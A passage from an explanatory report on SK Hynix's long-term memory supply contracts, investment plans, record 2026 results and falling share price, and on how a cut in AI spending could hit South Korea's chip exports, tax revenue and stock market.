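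SK Hynix's agreements are stronger because they last longer, include deposits and limit how far the price can fall. Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026) quotes Park Jun-deok, head of DRAM marketing, as saying that the purchase commitments and deposits are meant to make customers honor the contracts.

The solar industry tried similar contracts in the 2000s, when it was short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells. Panel makers made advance payments and promised to pay for fixed amounts whether or not they took delivery. When the price of polysilicon collapsed, many panel makers renegotiated or stopped buying. Hemlock, an American supplier, sued a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld and won about $793 million in 2016. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

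A contract of this kind is worth only as much as the customer can pay. Amazon or Microsoft could afford to honour theirs in almost any downturn. An AI company that depends on raising new money every year might not be able to, because it would struggle to raise that money if AI spending fell.

### Restraint in investment

Song Hyun-jong, SK Hynix's head of corporate strategy, said in July that the company's expansion was unlikely to cause immediate oversupply because it would be in line with confirmed demand, Money Today reported. In October, managers added that building more factories no longer increased supply proportionally, because HBM and advanced processes need more equipment and space per bit.

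Some evidence suggests that SK Hynix is investing with restraint. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, around twice what it is investing. In July it expected to invest an amount in the high 40 trillions of won, according to Dolphin Research. Gains on its stake in Kioxia pay for part of the return, so the comparison slightly overstates its caution.

SK Hynix's plan to finish buildings early and install tools later could also dampen the cycle. A maker that can add output in one or two years doesn't have to predict demand as far ahead. But if all the makers have empty buildings ready, they can all add output at once when prices are high.

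Chey sounded much less restrained. In the August interview where he described the longer cycle, he said SK Hynix was doing all it could to expand capacity and secure its market share. A month earlier, he had said the AI era required decisions and investment ten times as fast as before. A company determined to keep its share has to expand when Samsung does, and the makers can't agree to hold back without breaking competition law. CXMT has even less reason to hold back because it is trying to gain share.

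Output can grow quickly even without new buildings. SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in bits rose by a high single-digit percentage in the second quarter and about 10% in the third, and it expected a rise of around 25% in the fourth. If it meets that forecast, it will ship nearly 50% more bits than in the first quarter. Much of this growth comes from M15X and the 1c process, and the company can't repeat such a jump every quarter, but it is still fast for a company that describes its supply as limited until 2030.

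Falling share prices may restrain investment more reliably than promises. In October SK Hynix dropped plans to list Solidigm, its American NAND subsidiary, on the stock market. The listing was meant to raise money for new production, but the company judged market conditions too poor, Evertiq reported.

### Record profits and a falling share price

Another bust would hurt SK Hynix's shareholders but would probably not threaten the company. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, more than four times that of a year earlier. Its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, four times what it earned in the whole of 2018, the peak of the previous data-centre boom. In the first nine months of 2026 it made 181.5 trillion won, according to 권 and 박, enough to cover a loss like that of 2023 more than 20 times over. At the end of September it had 98.7 trillion won more cash than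 debt.

Net profit was 39.8 trillion won, much lower than operating profit. Apart from its memory sales, the company lost 11.6 trillion won on currency movements and 22.9 trillion won when the value of its investments fell.

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, wrote that boom and bust was giving way to a contracted business "for now". Investors seem to have doubted that the change would last. The shares jumped on 28 October, the day of the results, but were still worth only about half as much as at their mid-year peak.

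The shares fell further in November, to 1,085,000 won on the 23rd. They recovered to 1,337,000 won on 3 December, helped by record South Korean chip exports (*SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026)). The next day they fell 6.3%, to 1,253,000 won, because of the report about OpenAI's revenue (윤 (2026), in *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'*).

SK Hynix had roughly 700 million shares and was then worth about 880 trillion won, or 2.6 times its annualized third-quarter operating profit. Investors would pay far more if they expected such profits to last. Kwak's managers said in October that the shares were undervalued. They would be right if the shortage continued to 2030, because the company would earn its whole market value several years before then.

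Investors who bought at the July listing in New York have lost money. They paid $149 for a security that represents a tenth of a Seoul share. On 4 December a tenth of a Seoul share was worth about $95, 36% less. Chey had said in July that management's job was to defend the $149 price by turning the company's potential into results. The company has since produced those results, but its share price has still fallen.

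Share prices are a poor guide to exactly when memory prices will turn. On 3 December Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said that Samsung and SK Hynix had become attractive because their shares had fallen too far, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares rise for 6th day to 1-month high on tech rally* (2026). A day later, though the supply of memory had barely changed, he warned that OpenAI's slowdown could lead to cuts in data-centre investment and raise concerns about memory demand.

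DRAM contract prices were still rising in early December, though more slowly, and TrendForce expected NAND prices to start falling in early 2027. In 2018, too, SK Hynix's shares peaked in May, four months before the DRAM contract price began to fall.

### What a cut in AI spending would do to South Korea

On 27 October the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's chip exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of its previous forecast if large American technology companies cut their spending on AI infrastructure. The country's total exports passed $800 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and were on track to exceed $1 trillion for the year, Ganglani reported. The shortfall could therefore equal nearly a tenth of the country's annual exports.

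The bank's $100 billion estimate is mild compared with earlier downturns. Chip exports reached a record $62.98 billion in November, and $100 billion is about 13% of a year's exports at that rate. Chip exports fell 26% in 2019 and 24% in 2023. A fall of a quarter from November's level would reduce them by about $190 billion a year. However, the estimate is the difference between two of the bank's forecasts, so exports could fall $100 billion short of the earlier forecast without dropping that much from one year to the next.

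The government would lose tax revenue too. In 2023 it collected 56.4 trillion won less than it had budgeted for, and the chip slump was one of the main causes. If SK Hynix pays about a quarter of its operating profit in tax, it would owe around 45 trillion won for the first nine months of 2026 alone. If the government planned its spending around such sums, a slump would leave a much larger shortfall than in 2023.

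South Korean savers are exposed through the stock market. The KOSPI, the country's main share index, rose 6.6% to 6,012 points on the day of SK Hynix's results (Lee, *SK hynix eases AI peak fears, pushing KOSPI above 6,000*, 2026). It fell by more than 6% on 25 November as doubts about AI returned (The Korea Herald, *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties*, 2026), and lost another 5% on 4 December, closing at 5,242. Moves this large in a national index are unusual outside a financial crisis, and these happened while South Korea's chip exports were at a record high.
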